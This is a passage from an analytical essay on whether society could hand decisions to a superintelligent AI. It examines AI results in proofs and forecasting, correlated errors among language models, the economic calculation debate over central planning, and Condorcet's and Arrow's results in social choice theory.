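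A supporter of handover could add that a superior system could consult the crowd rather than compete with it, by reading market prices and asking people what they know. It could always repeat the crowd's answer, so it need never do worse than the crowd, provided it could tell when to leave that answer unchanged. It could also simulate the crowd by working out what millions of different people would say, or contain a crowd of its own if its makers built it as a kind of market or parliament with many different members.

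These replies weaken Weyl's objection, but they also change the comparison. A system that consults people still needs them to form opinions worth consulting. If it contains people as working parts, it is close to the institutions Weyl recommends, which combine human and machine intelligence. He and the supporter would then disagree mostly about who makes the final decision, which Capacity doesn't settle.

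### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that an AI system can outdo an entire profession. In July 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about reversing polynomial equations that had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had been verified by the next morning. In September, as Scientific American reported, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, sometimes "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the conjecture that no short calculation can produce certain algebraic quantities, which had been open since the late 1970s.

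In this contest, the machine beat a group with good institutions, not just one clever person. Mathematicians publish their partial results, train successors and take up problems where others got stuck, much like the relay teams in Hong and Page's theorem. They had been working on the Riemann hypothesis this way since 1859.

But Claude had help from the mathematicians it outperformed. It learned from their published work, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge steered the search. The contest was therefore between mathematicians with Claude and mathematicians without it. The result is still impressive, but it is better evidence that Claude is a very good collaborator than that it can do without human help.

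### Why a policy is not like a proof

People can accept these proofs without trusting the systems that wrote them. Lean, the programming language that OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof, lets an author write out every step so that a computer can check it mechanically against fixed rules. Loupia (2026) reports in *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* that several specialists had run the Riemann proof through the checker without error by 21 November, although none of them yet understood it. The first version had 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A person who wants to know what the proof establishes only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it.

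With a checker, failed attempts also do little harm. A system can try ten thousand bad proofs, because the checker will reject them all and the system needs only one that works.

Now suppose the system recommends moving everyone out of the valley. An engineer can check its calculations of water levels, but nobody can write down in Lean how much the residents' homes matter compared with their safety, or run the policy through a checker before adopting it. If the government moves people out, it will never see what would have happened if they had stayed, and if the policy is a mistake, the residents have already lost their homes. So a system could be far better than every mathematician at finding proofs without giving people a comparable way to know that its policies were better than their own.

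### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasts are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than policies. Nobody can verify a forecast when it is made, but events eventually show whether it was right, and a long series of forecasts is a fair measure of judgement about the world.

In an early study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. Douven (2026) reports in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. But with 31 questions, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference.

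Researchers have since moved to comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mainly using an ongoing test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

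Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had "left the track two years ago". The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute had acknowledged that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

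The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by asking people and machines the same questions at the same time. It pools the forecasts of ten professionals and compares them with the pooled forecasts of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
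| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest results, published on 1 December, the remaining gap between the professionals and the bots was far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In a separate open contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot was leading on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such bots.

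So the best AI forecasters are roughly level with the best human ones. For Capacity, however, a large crowd is the more relevant comparison, and the closest measure of a crowd's judgment is the price on a prediction market, which combines the bets of everyone who trades there. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price on its market questions, so it also tests whether a system that can consult the crowd ever does worse than it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Most of those with enough settled questions, 442 in all, did worse than the price they had been given. None reliably did better, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

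There is some evidence that AI systems can beat a crowd. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Making that much requires disagreeing with the market price. But a trader can bet only on markets where the price looks wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores forecasts on questions it chooses. The founder also said he couldn't repeat the result because his system had already taken the easiest profits. AI systems can probably beat a small or careless crowd, but they have not yet been shown to beat a good one on all kinds of questions.

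Bots may never outperform professional forecasters by much. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that these events depend heavily on chance, and that people are already close to the limit of what anyone could foresee. The Metaculus scores so far are consistent with this view, but they are equally consistent with bots being about to pass the professionals. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, even a superintelligence would have little to add on such questions.

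### Forecasting what a decision would do

A government needs to know what will happen if it does one thing rather than another, and AI forecasters have proved themselves least on this kind of question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

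Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to build levees where they expect floods, so a valley that gets a new levee may well be more likely to flood than one that doesn't. A minister who concluded that levees cause floods would be seriously mistaken. She needs a causal forecast, which compares the same valley with and without the levee.

Alexander explains that a system might do this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and then changing only one circumstance. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. Since nobody can rerun history to find out, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload an old position, change one thing and see what follows. Skill at the game may not carry over to real governments.

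Alexander also mentions a failure that human and AI forecasters shared. In the summer of 2026, the leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Consulting both groups would have given false reassurance, because both estimates were too low.

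### Do many copies make a crowd?

Supporters sometimes imagine a superintelligence as millions of AI instances working together, like a smarter version of humanity. How closely these instances would resemble a crowd of people depends on how much their mistakes differ from one another.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much averaging reduces error on questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models and averaged them in teams of up to thirty copies. The typical team cut the error of a single copy by 1.7 per cent, whereas a team of thirty would have cut it by 74 to 79 per cent if the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the truth.

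The same correlation that limits voters explains why. When N members' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent members, namely

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For copies of one model, the correlation ρ was typically about 0.91, so thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent estimators, and a million would be equivalent to hardly more. Drawing the answers from different models lowered ρ to 0.59, which made thirty answers equivalent to 1.65 independent estimators.

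Three rounds of debate removed 93 per cent of the disagreement within teams but almost none of the error their members shared. Making the answers more random changed the teams' error by about 1 per cent at most. The researchers also gave each copy a different prompt, a crude way to simulate a varied crowd. Those teams did better, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tried. All 15 models were small by current standards, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the best systems.

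Larger models from rival companies can make the same mistakes, which limits the variety they add. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

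Random choice is a fairly easy baseline to exceed, since a good exam contains tempting wrong answers that would attract people too. Accurate models may also look alike because they miss only the most misleading questions. But the trend is a concern for anyone who hopes to check one advanced system against another, because the check becomes less independent as the systems improve.

The evidence from open-ended questions is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 such questions to dozens of models and scored answers from different models as 71 to 82 per cent similar in meaning, on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

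Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They also found that answers to the same question often score as highly similar even when they express quite different ideas. Some of the effect survived their stricter test, and 80 per cent of the answers in their own sample of 15 newer models still used the river metaphor. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unknown whether people would be more original.

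Combining different models can help if someone weights them well. Douven gave 15 models 254 questions from a prediction market and trained a simple program to weight their forecasts. On questions whose answers could not have been in any model's training data, the weighted combination beat every single model. The models still did substantially worse than the market, though Douven had told them not to search the internet. Simply adding more bots did not help on Metaculus. The ten best scored −0.26 against the professionals in the summer, while a pool of all 274 scored −12.08, partly because it included so many weak forecasters.

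In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. The vote did worse because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean would have identified the correct answer. No such checker exists for legal questions or for deciding what to do about the valley, so running more copies produces more agreement without making the answer much more likely to be right.

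## Could a single planner know enough to run an economy?

An AI system could reason better than every hydrologist in the country and still not know that one culvert in the valley clogs with leaves every autumn. The farmer who clears it knows, but may never have told anyone. Under the premise of Information, the system could obtain knowledge like this. Economists have argued about a very similar assumption for a century, in debating whether a planner, a single agent that decides centrally how a society uses its resources, could run an economy as well as a market does. Most of them imagined a government office, but much of the argument also applies to a machine.

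Critics raise three objections to a single planner, and both sides often confuse them. The planner might have every relevant fact and still be unable to compute a good plan. It might be unable to collect the facts, because they are scattered among millions of people who can't always put them into words. Or the facts might not exist yet, because only competition between firms would create them. Greater intelligence would help a lot with the computation, but much less with facts that nobody has recorded or that don't exist.

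### From Mises to Lange's computer

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He imagined a state that owns every mine, factory and machine but lets citizens swap the goods they receive. Smokers would trade cigars for cigarettes, which would give cigars a price in cigarettes, but blast furnaces would have no price because nobody would buy or sell them.

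Mises thought the state could easily decide whether it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, but would struggle to decide how to produce things. For example, it might have to choose between building a hydroelectric power station and mining more coal. Each option uses labour, steel and land that would have been useful elsewhere, and without prices the planners have no common unit for totalling what they give up. Mises concluded that they would be groping in the dark. A father running a self-sufficient household can manage without prices because he can watch the whole process from beginning to end, but Mises thought no single person's mind could do this for a modern economy.

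That last step relies on the limits of the human mind. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates the theory as a system of axioms, explicitly applies only to the human planners that Mises and his successors wrote about, and not to a planner with the powers of a deity. Supporters of handover are proposing a planner with abilities somewhere between the two.

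The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in 1936 and 1937 with a scheme he called market socialism. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* explains that the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices. The board would tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at the current prices. It could start with any price for steel, then raise it if steel ran short or lower it if steel piled up. After enough rounds, supply would match demand for every good, including blast furnaces. Lange in effect accepted that a planner needs prices, but he thought prices could work without private owners.

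*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) shifted the debate from prices to knowledge. Hayek agreed that anyone who had all the facts could work out the best use of resources by logic, but he argued that the facts are never "given" to a single mind. For example, one person knows of a machine that is standing idle, and a shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. This is dispersed knowledge, meaning knowledge of particular circumstances that is scattered among many people, none of whom has all of it. Much of it is out of date within days, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

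The man on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices gave him just enough information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users cut back without needing to know why.

Hayek also argued that even a single mind with all the data for a small economy would not rework the entire plan after every small change. It would give each resource a number reflecting how useful that resource was elsewhere, and use those numbers to adjust a few quantities at a time. An AI planner would therefore probably use something like prices in its own calculations. Unlike with market prices, nobody would lose money when these numbers were wrong.

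In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that he would now simply put the equations into an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. The blog Conversable Economist quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to fall back on the market. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, has similarly predicted that big data and AI will make a planned economy possible.

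The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela replied to both men in a 2023 article that the blog discusses. They think Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. That is a fair criticism of the essay, but computation is also a real obstacle, and Lange badly underestimated it.

### How much arithmetic would a plan take?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), estimated the cost of computing a national plan. He granted the planners all the facts they could want, and a settled list of how much each product is worth. Their task is then a linear programme, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered for planning production. It can be written as

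maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x,

where y is the list of quantities to produce, v the value of each product, x the available resources and C a table of how much of each resource each product uses.

With n products and m constraints, the best general methods that Shalizi knew of needed a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is how far from the best plan the planners are willing to end up. If the constraints multiply along with the products, the work grows as n to the power 3.5. Making the problem a thousand times larger therefore takes 1,000^3.5, or roughly 30 billion, times the work.

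The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. A good desktop program in 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in each place as a separate product. With a thousand places there are 12 billion products, and because solving time grows much faster than the number of products, the one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

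Accepting a slightly worse plan reduces the computation only slightly, because computing time depends on ε only through a logarithm. As far as Shalizi knew, computing the right prices and letting firms do the rest was just as hard as computing the plan. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if the plane is nearly empty, which breaks the assumptions of linear programming, and no general method can solve such problems quickly.

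Some readers answered that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that planning was feasible. Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have proposed a system, which *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes as planning in physical units and balancing supplies by repeated calculation. The system takes advantage of the fact that most products use only a few others directly. A loaf of bread needs flour but no ball bearings, so a computer can skip most of the table.

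Suppose a plan calls for 95 tonnes of steel for final use. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for mining equipment. The 95 tonnes of steel need 47.5 tonnes of coal, which need another 4.75 tonnes of steel, and so on. The totals soon settle at 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. The work in each round grows only in proportion to the number of products times their average number of direct inputs. For 12 billion products with a hundred inputs each, a round takes 1.2 trillion multiplications, which a supercomputer can do in well under a second.

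Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepted the mathematics, which dates from the early nineteenth century, but replied that it solves a different problem. In the steel example, somebody has already decided to make 95 tonnes using coal. Planners also have to choose between coal and electric furnaces, and between steel and timber bridges, and the best choice depends on how scarce everything is elsewhere. Adding up the inputs is one step, which they would repeat many times before reaching a plan. Shalizi called it "preposterously optimistic" to mistake this for the hard part. He acknowledged that Cockshott's later papers state the full problem correctly, though they don't discuss how much harder it is.

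Shalizi seems to have the stronger argument here. But he asked the planner to find a nearly perfect plan, and the modest case for handover only requires a better plan than people get now. Markets don't find the perfect plan either. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that traders who deal in pairs can reach a set of equilibrium prices faster than any known central method, but the result depends partly on who happened to trade first.

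More intelligence would probably weaken this objection the most, since Shalizi himself says the difficulties are "about scale, not principle". The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel notes that a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, thanks to faster computers and better algorithms. If an AI system found a method that cut the power from 3.5 to 2.5, Shalizi's thousand years would shrink to one. If the work grew only in proportion to the number of products, which he thinks is the best anyone can hope for, it would take 17 minutes. A system that can prove VP ≠ VNP could plausibly find such improvements.

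### Facts that never reach the planner

A planner with unlimited computing power would still need information. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) observes that the information for collective decisions almost always starts out spread over a population, whereas the computation can happen in one place or in many. An election commission collects millions of votes and counts them centrally, and an auctioneer does the same with bids. So dispersed knowledge alone does not rule out a central decision, but the planner would have difficulty with knowledge that is harder to communicate than a vote.

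Some of this knowledge could be passed on to a planner, but nobody would think to ask for it. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. A planner can look up her income and her commute. But to find the best arrangement, it would also need to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

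Other knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it but can't fully put it into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who meets a business owner to discuss extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from their earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues if asked.

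Tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to machines than it once seemed. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, thought that studying the theory of the motor car could never replace a driver's skill. He was right about the theory, but self-driving cars learn largely from examples and now drive well. The Cosmos Institute essay accepts this but argues that the bank manager's task is different in kind, because she interprets people rather than moving through space. Its further claim that more processing power has no bearing on this gap is too confident, since people used to make similar claims about driving.

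The essay is more persuasive about data. If a bank records only the transcript of the meeting and the outcome of the loan, a system that learns from those records has no direct evidence of the handshake or the pauses. A more intelligent system could infer more from the same records and would have a better idea of what else to record. For example, it might work out from satellite images that water backs up behind a certain culvert. But it would still need cameras or people in the right places, and people sometimes have good reasons to mislead a planner.

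Hayek also argued that local knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. This part of his argument is much weaker now. In 1945 a central office could store little more than totals, whereas Walmart now records individual sales at each store.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

If AI makes local knowledge easier to record and move, the best place to make decisions may change. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this for a business, such as a café chain, with two local managers and a headquarters. Each can make an effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. Owning a café helps in the bargaining, because an owner could run it alone, and people who expect to bargain well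 try harder beforehand.

The model divides the proceeds among headquarters and the two managers by the Shapley value, which pays each the average of what they would add if the three arrived in a random order. One time in three, a given manager arrives last and completes the group. One time in six, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half of cases, she arrives before headquarters and can only work alone.

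Now let v be what a little more effort from the manager adds when she works with headquarters on one café. If headquarters controls both cafés, the same effort adds λv, where λ is at least 1 and measures the benefit of running the cafés together. If she works alone in a café that she owns, it adds αv, where α is between 0 and 1. Her reward for arriving last is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest of her reward for extra effort is

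- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, because she then has nothing to run alone
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns a café.

Central ownership therefore gives the manager more reason to make an effort when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns both cafés as when it doesn't, so central ownership produces more overall if this condition holds. For example, if a manager working alone could achieve 20 per cent of what she achieves with headquarters, running the cafés together has to make her effort more than 60 per cent more productive to meet the condition.

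Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and she can't pass that knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager working with it, it can run only that manager's café, so λ drops out of her reward. She then gets v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns the café, so the managers should own the cafés. But if AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the original condition applies again, and central ownership is better whenever coordination matters enough.

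AI also increases the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. If it can handle only K out of N, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and the same 20 per cent, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle fifty cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all hundred.

The model makes clear what would follow if AI could codify local knowledge, but it isn't evidence that AI will. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that AI already does this in some fields, and they accept that rare situations and unusual tastes are harder to capture. They also note that if AI can carry headquarters' knowledge to the café, the manager there may no longer need headquarters. They still expect the centre to gain when the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

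Planning a whole economy is much harder than running a café chain. The chain buys its flour at a market price, and everyone in the model agrees on what counts as output. A planner who had replaced the market would need another way to price flour, which is the problem Mises raised.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* develops a version of this objection for current AI. It argues that AI models learn from data that markets produced, and that these data lack opportunity costs, meaning what people gave up to get what they bought. A till receipt shows that a customer paid £3 for ice cream, but not that she would have paid £5 or what else the dairy could have made with the cream. Competitive bidding reveals some of this, so a planner who abolished markets would also cut off the supply of new evidence. The objection is weaker against a planner who kept markets and corrected them only where they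 worked badly. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, favours something like this, arguing that AI planning works best inside a competitive economy guided by prices.

### Facts that do not exist yet

Even if a planner could collect everything anyone knows, Boettke and Candela would still object, because they regard the market as "a social learning process" that produces knowledge as well as passing it on. Conversable Economist gives the general argument that consumers don't know what they would choose until they have the choice, and that firms don't know how they will cope with a new technology until it arrives. In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu also reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as with using it.

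The Cosmos Institute essay illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's market research consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman against the objections of the rest of the company. It was a success. The essay argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

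This example shows a survey failing more clearly than it shows central decision-making failing. Morita had the authority to overrule his own company and the judgement to be right when the available data pointed the other way. A superintelligent planner might apply judgement like his to thousands of products at once. It might also predict how tastes would change after a launch, which Sony's researchers never asked about.

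But nobody could have confirmed that Morita was right before the Walkman went on sale, and plenty of confident founders have been wrong. A planner would also have to try things out, and it could do so by selling ten designs in ten towns. It would not have a rival who could launch an eleventh design after the planner had rejected it. Greater intelligence should mean fewer failed experiments, but it does not remove the need for experiments or for people who are free to run the ones the planner thinks are foolish. (The same question arises in politics, where the experiments are laws.)

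Martinelli goes further and argues that no AI could do the entrepreneur's job. He divides agents into three kinds. A speed camera is active, because it responds to passing cars in a fixed way. A chess program is reactive, because it finds its own way to a goal that someone else has set. People are proactive, because they can set themselves new goals. Entrepreneurs use this ability to drive the market, while a planned economy has only managers and machines that carry out goals set from above. Martinelli concludes that planning is impossible in principle, however good the AI is.

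In a footnote, however, he assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, is also impossible in principle. If so, the debate is moot, because there will be no superintelligence to hand power to. But nothing else in his argument shows that an AI planner could not set new goals. Even if such an AI is possible, Martinelli would have a reasonable objection to any plan that leaves no room for people who want to depart from it.

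### What planners have managed so far

Soviet planners worked largely by hand. They drew up a balance sheet for each important product and tried to make expected supplies match expected uses. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a blog post based on two books about Soviet planning, calls this "kind of a trainwreck". One of the books quotes a researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent building models.

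In principle, the Soviet Union had better tools available. Kantorovich had worked out the mathematics, and in 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning. According to the Cosmos Institute, the network would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the authorities refused to pay. Shalizi notes that the Soviet Union never came close to planning its whole economy by optimisation. Its record is therefore strong evidence against planning with paper and bad data, but it doesn't test what a computer with good data could do. The record also counts against the strongest reading of Mises, since a state with no real market in factories and machines kept a large industrial economy going for decades, if wastefully. Mises's defenders can reply that Soviet planners could look up foreign prices, much as Mises thought state-owned firms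 in his day relied on the market economy around them.

Some of the worst Soviet disasters had little to do with a lack of knowledge. Acemoglu points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He thinks Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could. A better-informed Stalin might have extracted more, so the famine belongs under the Aims premise rather than the Information premise.

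Chile's Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government began in 1971, was more modest than its reputation. Factories sent in figures by telex, statistical software flagged anything unusual, and people decided how to respond. Fernández Salguero, drawing on the historian Eden Medina, describes it as a feedback system, not an attempt to compute the best plan for the country. The project suggests that even a government with very little computing power can get more up-to-date information from its factories. The military coup of 1973 ended it before anyone could tell whether it improved the economy.

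Large firms are the most successful planners. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a Martian whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Simon thought most of what the Martian saw would be green, in the United States as well as in the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today.

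So planning can work on a very large scale, and computers have helped it spread. But firms have advantages that a national planner would lack. Shalizi observes that profit gives them a clear measure of success, though he later accepted that other clear measures are possible. Firms can also compare their costs with rivals' prices, and if they plan badly enough, they go bankrupt and someone else takes over their customers. The growing share of the biggest retailers is weaker evidence for planning than it looks, because firms can also grow by buying their competitors.

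History offers no fair comparison between a modern computerised planner and a market, so Fernández Salguero compared them in a simulation. The planner lost less welfare than the better of two simulated markets in every simulated world, with an average loss of 0.10 compared with 0.27. Fernández Salguero then explains why this proves little. The planner used a table of which industries supply which, but the firms did not. About 41 per cent of the industries in a typical world had no firm, and no firm was allowed to enter. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance. Innovation appeared only as a penalty, so no firm could invent anything, which left out what Boettke and Candela consider the market's main advantage.

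### Planning an economy full of AI agents

By the time a superintelligence exists, firms and households will probably have very capable AI of their own, so it would be planning a different economy from today's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour centralised decision-making overall, but they mention this as a reason for doubt. Machines that make decisions also create more situations for other machines to deal with. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

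By Shalizi's formula, computing the plan would take 11 times the work if AI agents doubled the number of distinct products, perhaps by tailoring goods to individual buyers. Ten times as many products would take about 3,200 times the work. The agents would also try to predict the planner's decisions. If they expected it to ration copper next month, they would buy copper today, and the planner would have to allow for that when deciding whether to ration it. Human traders already buy ahead like this, but more slowly and with less foresight.

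In one respect, AI agents would be easier to plan for than people. A bank manager can't hand over what she has learned from twenty years of meetings, but the owner of an AI agent can copy the whole agent. If the planner had access to those copies, it would gain much of the knowledge that is tacit today. An economy of AI agents could therefore reduce the planner's knowledge problem but increase its computing problem. Which effect would be greater depends on whether the planner improves faster than all the agents combined, since being smarter than any one of them would not be enough.

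A planner with enough power could avoid the race by banning private AI or running every agent itself. That would make the economy much easier to plan, but only because other people's agents could no longer discover things the planner had missed.

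## Is there a best decision for people who want different things?

Shalizi's planners began with a settled list of what each product was worth. No society has such a list, because people disagree about what is valuable. The valley's residents could all accept the same flood forecast and cost estimate and still want different things done. Answers assumes that some collective decisions are better than others, which is easy to accept when a policy leaves everyone worse off but harder to apply when every option is someone's first choice.

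Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences or judgements into a collective one. Its best-known results seem to cast doubt on whether a best decision exists. There is a way to define one, but it requires someone to say how much each person's gains and losses should count.

### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose the government offers people in the valley a levee, compensation after each flood, or new homes elsewhere. A farmer most wants to keep his land. A shopkeeper would lose her shop to the levee. A teacher cares most about safety.

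| | Farmer | Shopkeeper | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Levee | Compensation | Moving |
| Second choice | Compensation | Moving | Levee |
| Third choice | Moving | Levee | Compensation |

The farmer and the teacher prefer the levee to compensation, so the levee wins that vote two to one. The farmer and the shopkeeper prefer compensation to moving, but the shopkeeper and the teacher prefer moving to the levee. So whichever option the government chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

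Condorcet described this cycle in 1785, in the same work as his jury theorem. The cycle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair puts the levee against compensation and then the winner against moving, moving wins. If the chair starts with compensation against moving, the levee wins. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any ranking of three options, a cycle occurs one time in 18. With a very large number of voters, it occurs just under 9 per cent of the time.

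Other voting rules always produce a winner, but not always the same one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) contains an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

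A Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Under ranked pairs, the three head-to-head votes form a cycle, and the narrowest result, A's win over B, is discarded, so B wins. A superintelligent system could run all three counts in an instant, but it could not determine from the ballots which count to use.

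### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, while still a graduate student, that the trouble goes beyond any particular voting rule. He looked for a procedure that takes everyone's ranking of the options and produces one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his five conditions, which in plain words are:

- Any preferences: the procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have.
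- A proper ranking: the result runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no person whose preferences the collective ranking follows every time.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, and more than one person, no procedure meets all five conditions.

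The three residents show roughly why. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows its members whenever they agree about two options, whatever anyone else thinks. If a procedure meets the first four conditions, unanimity makes all the residents together decisive, and the proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

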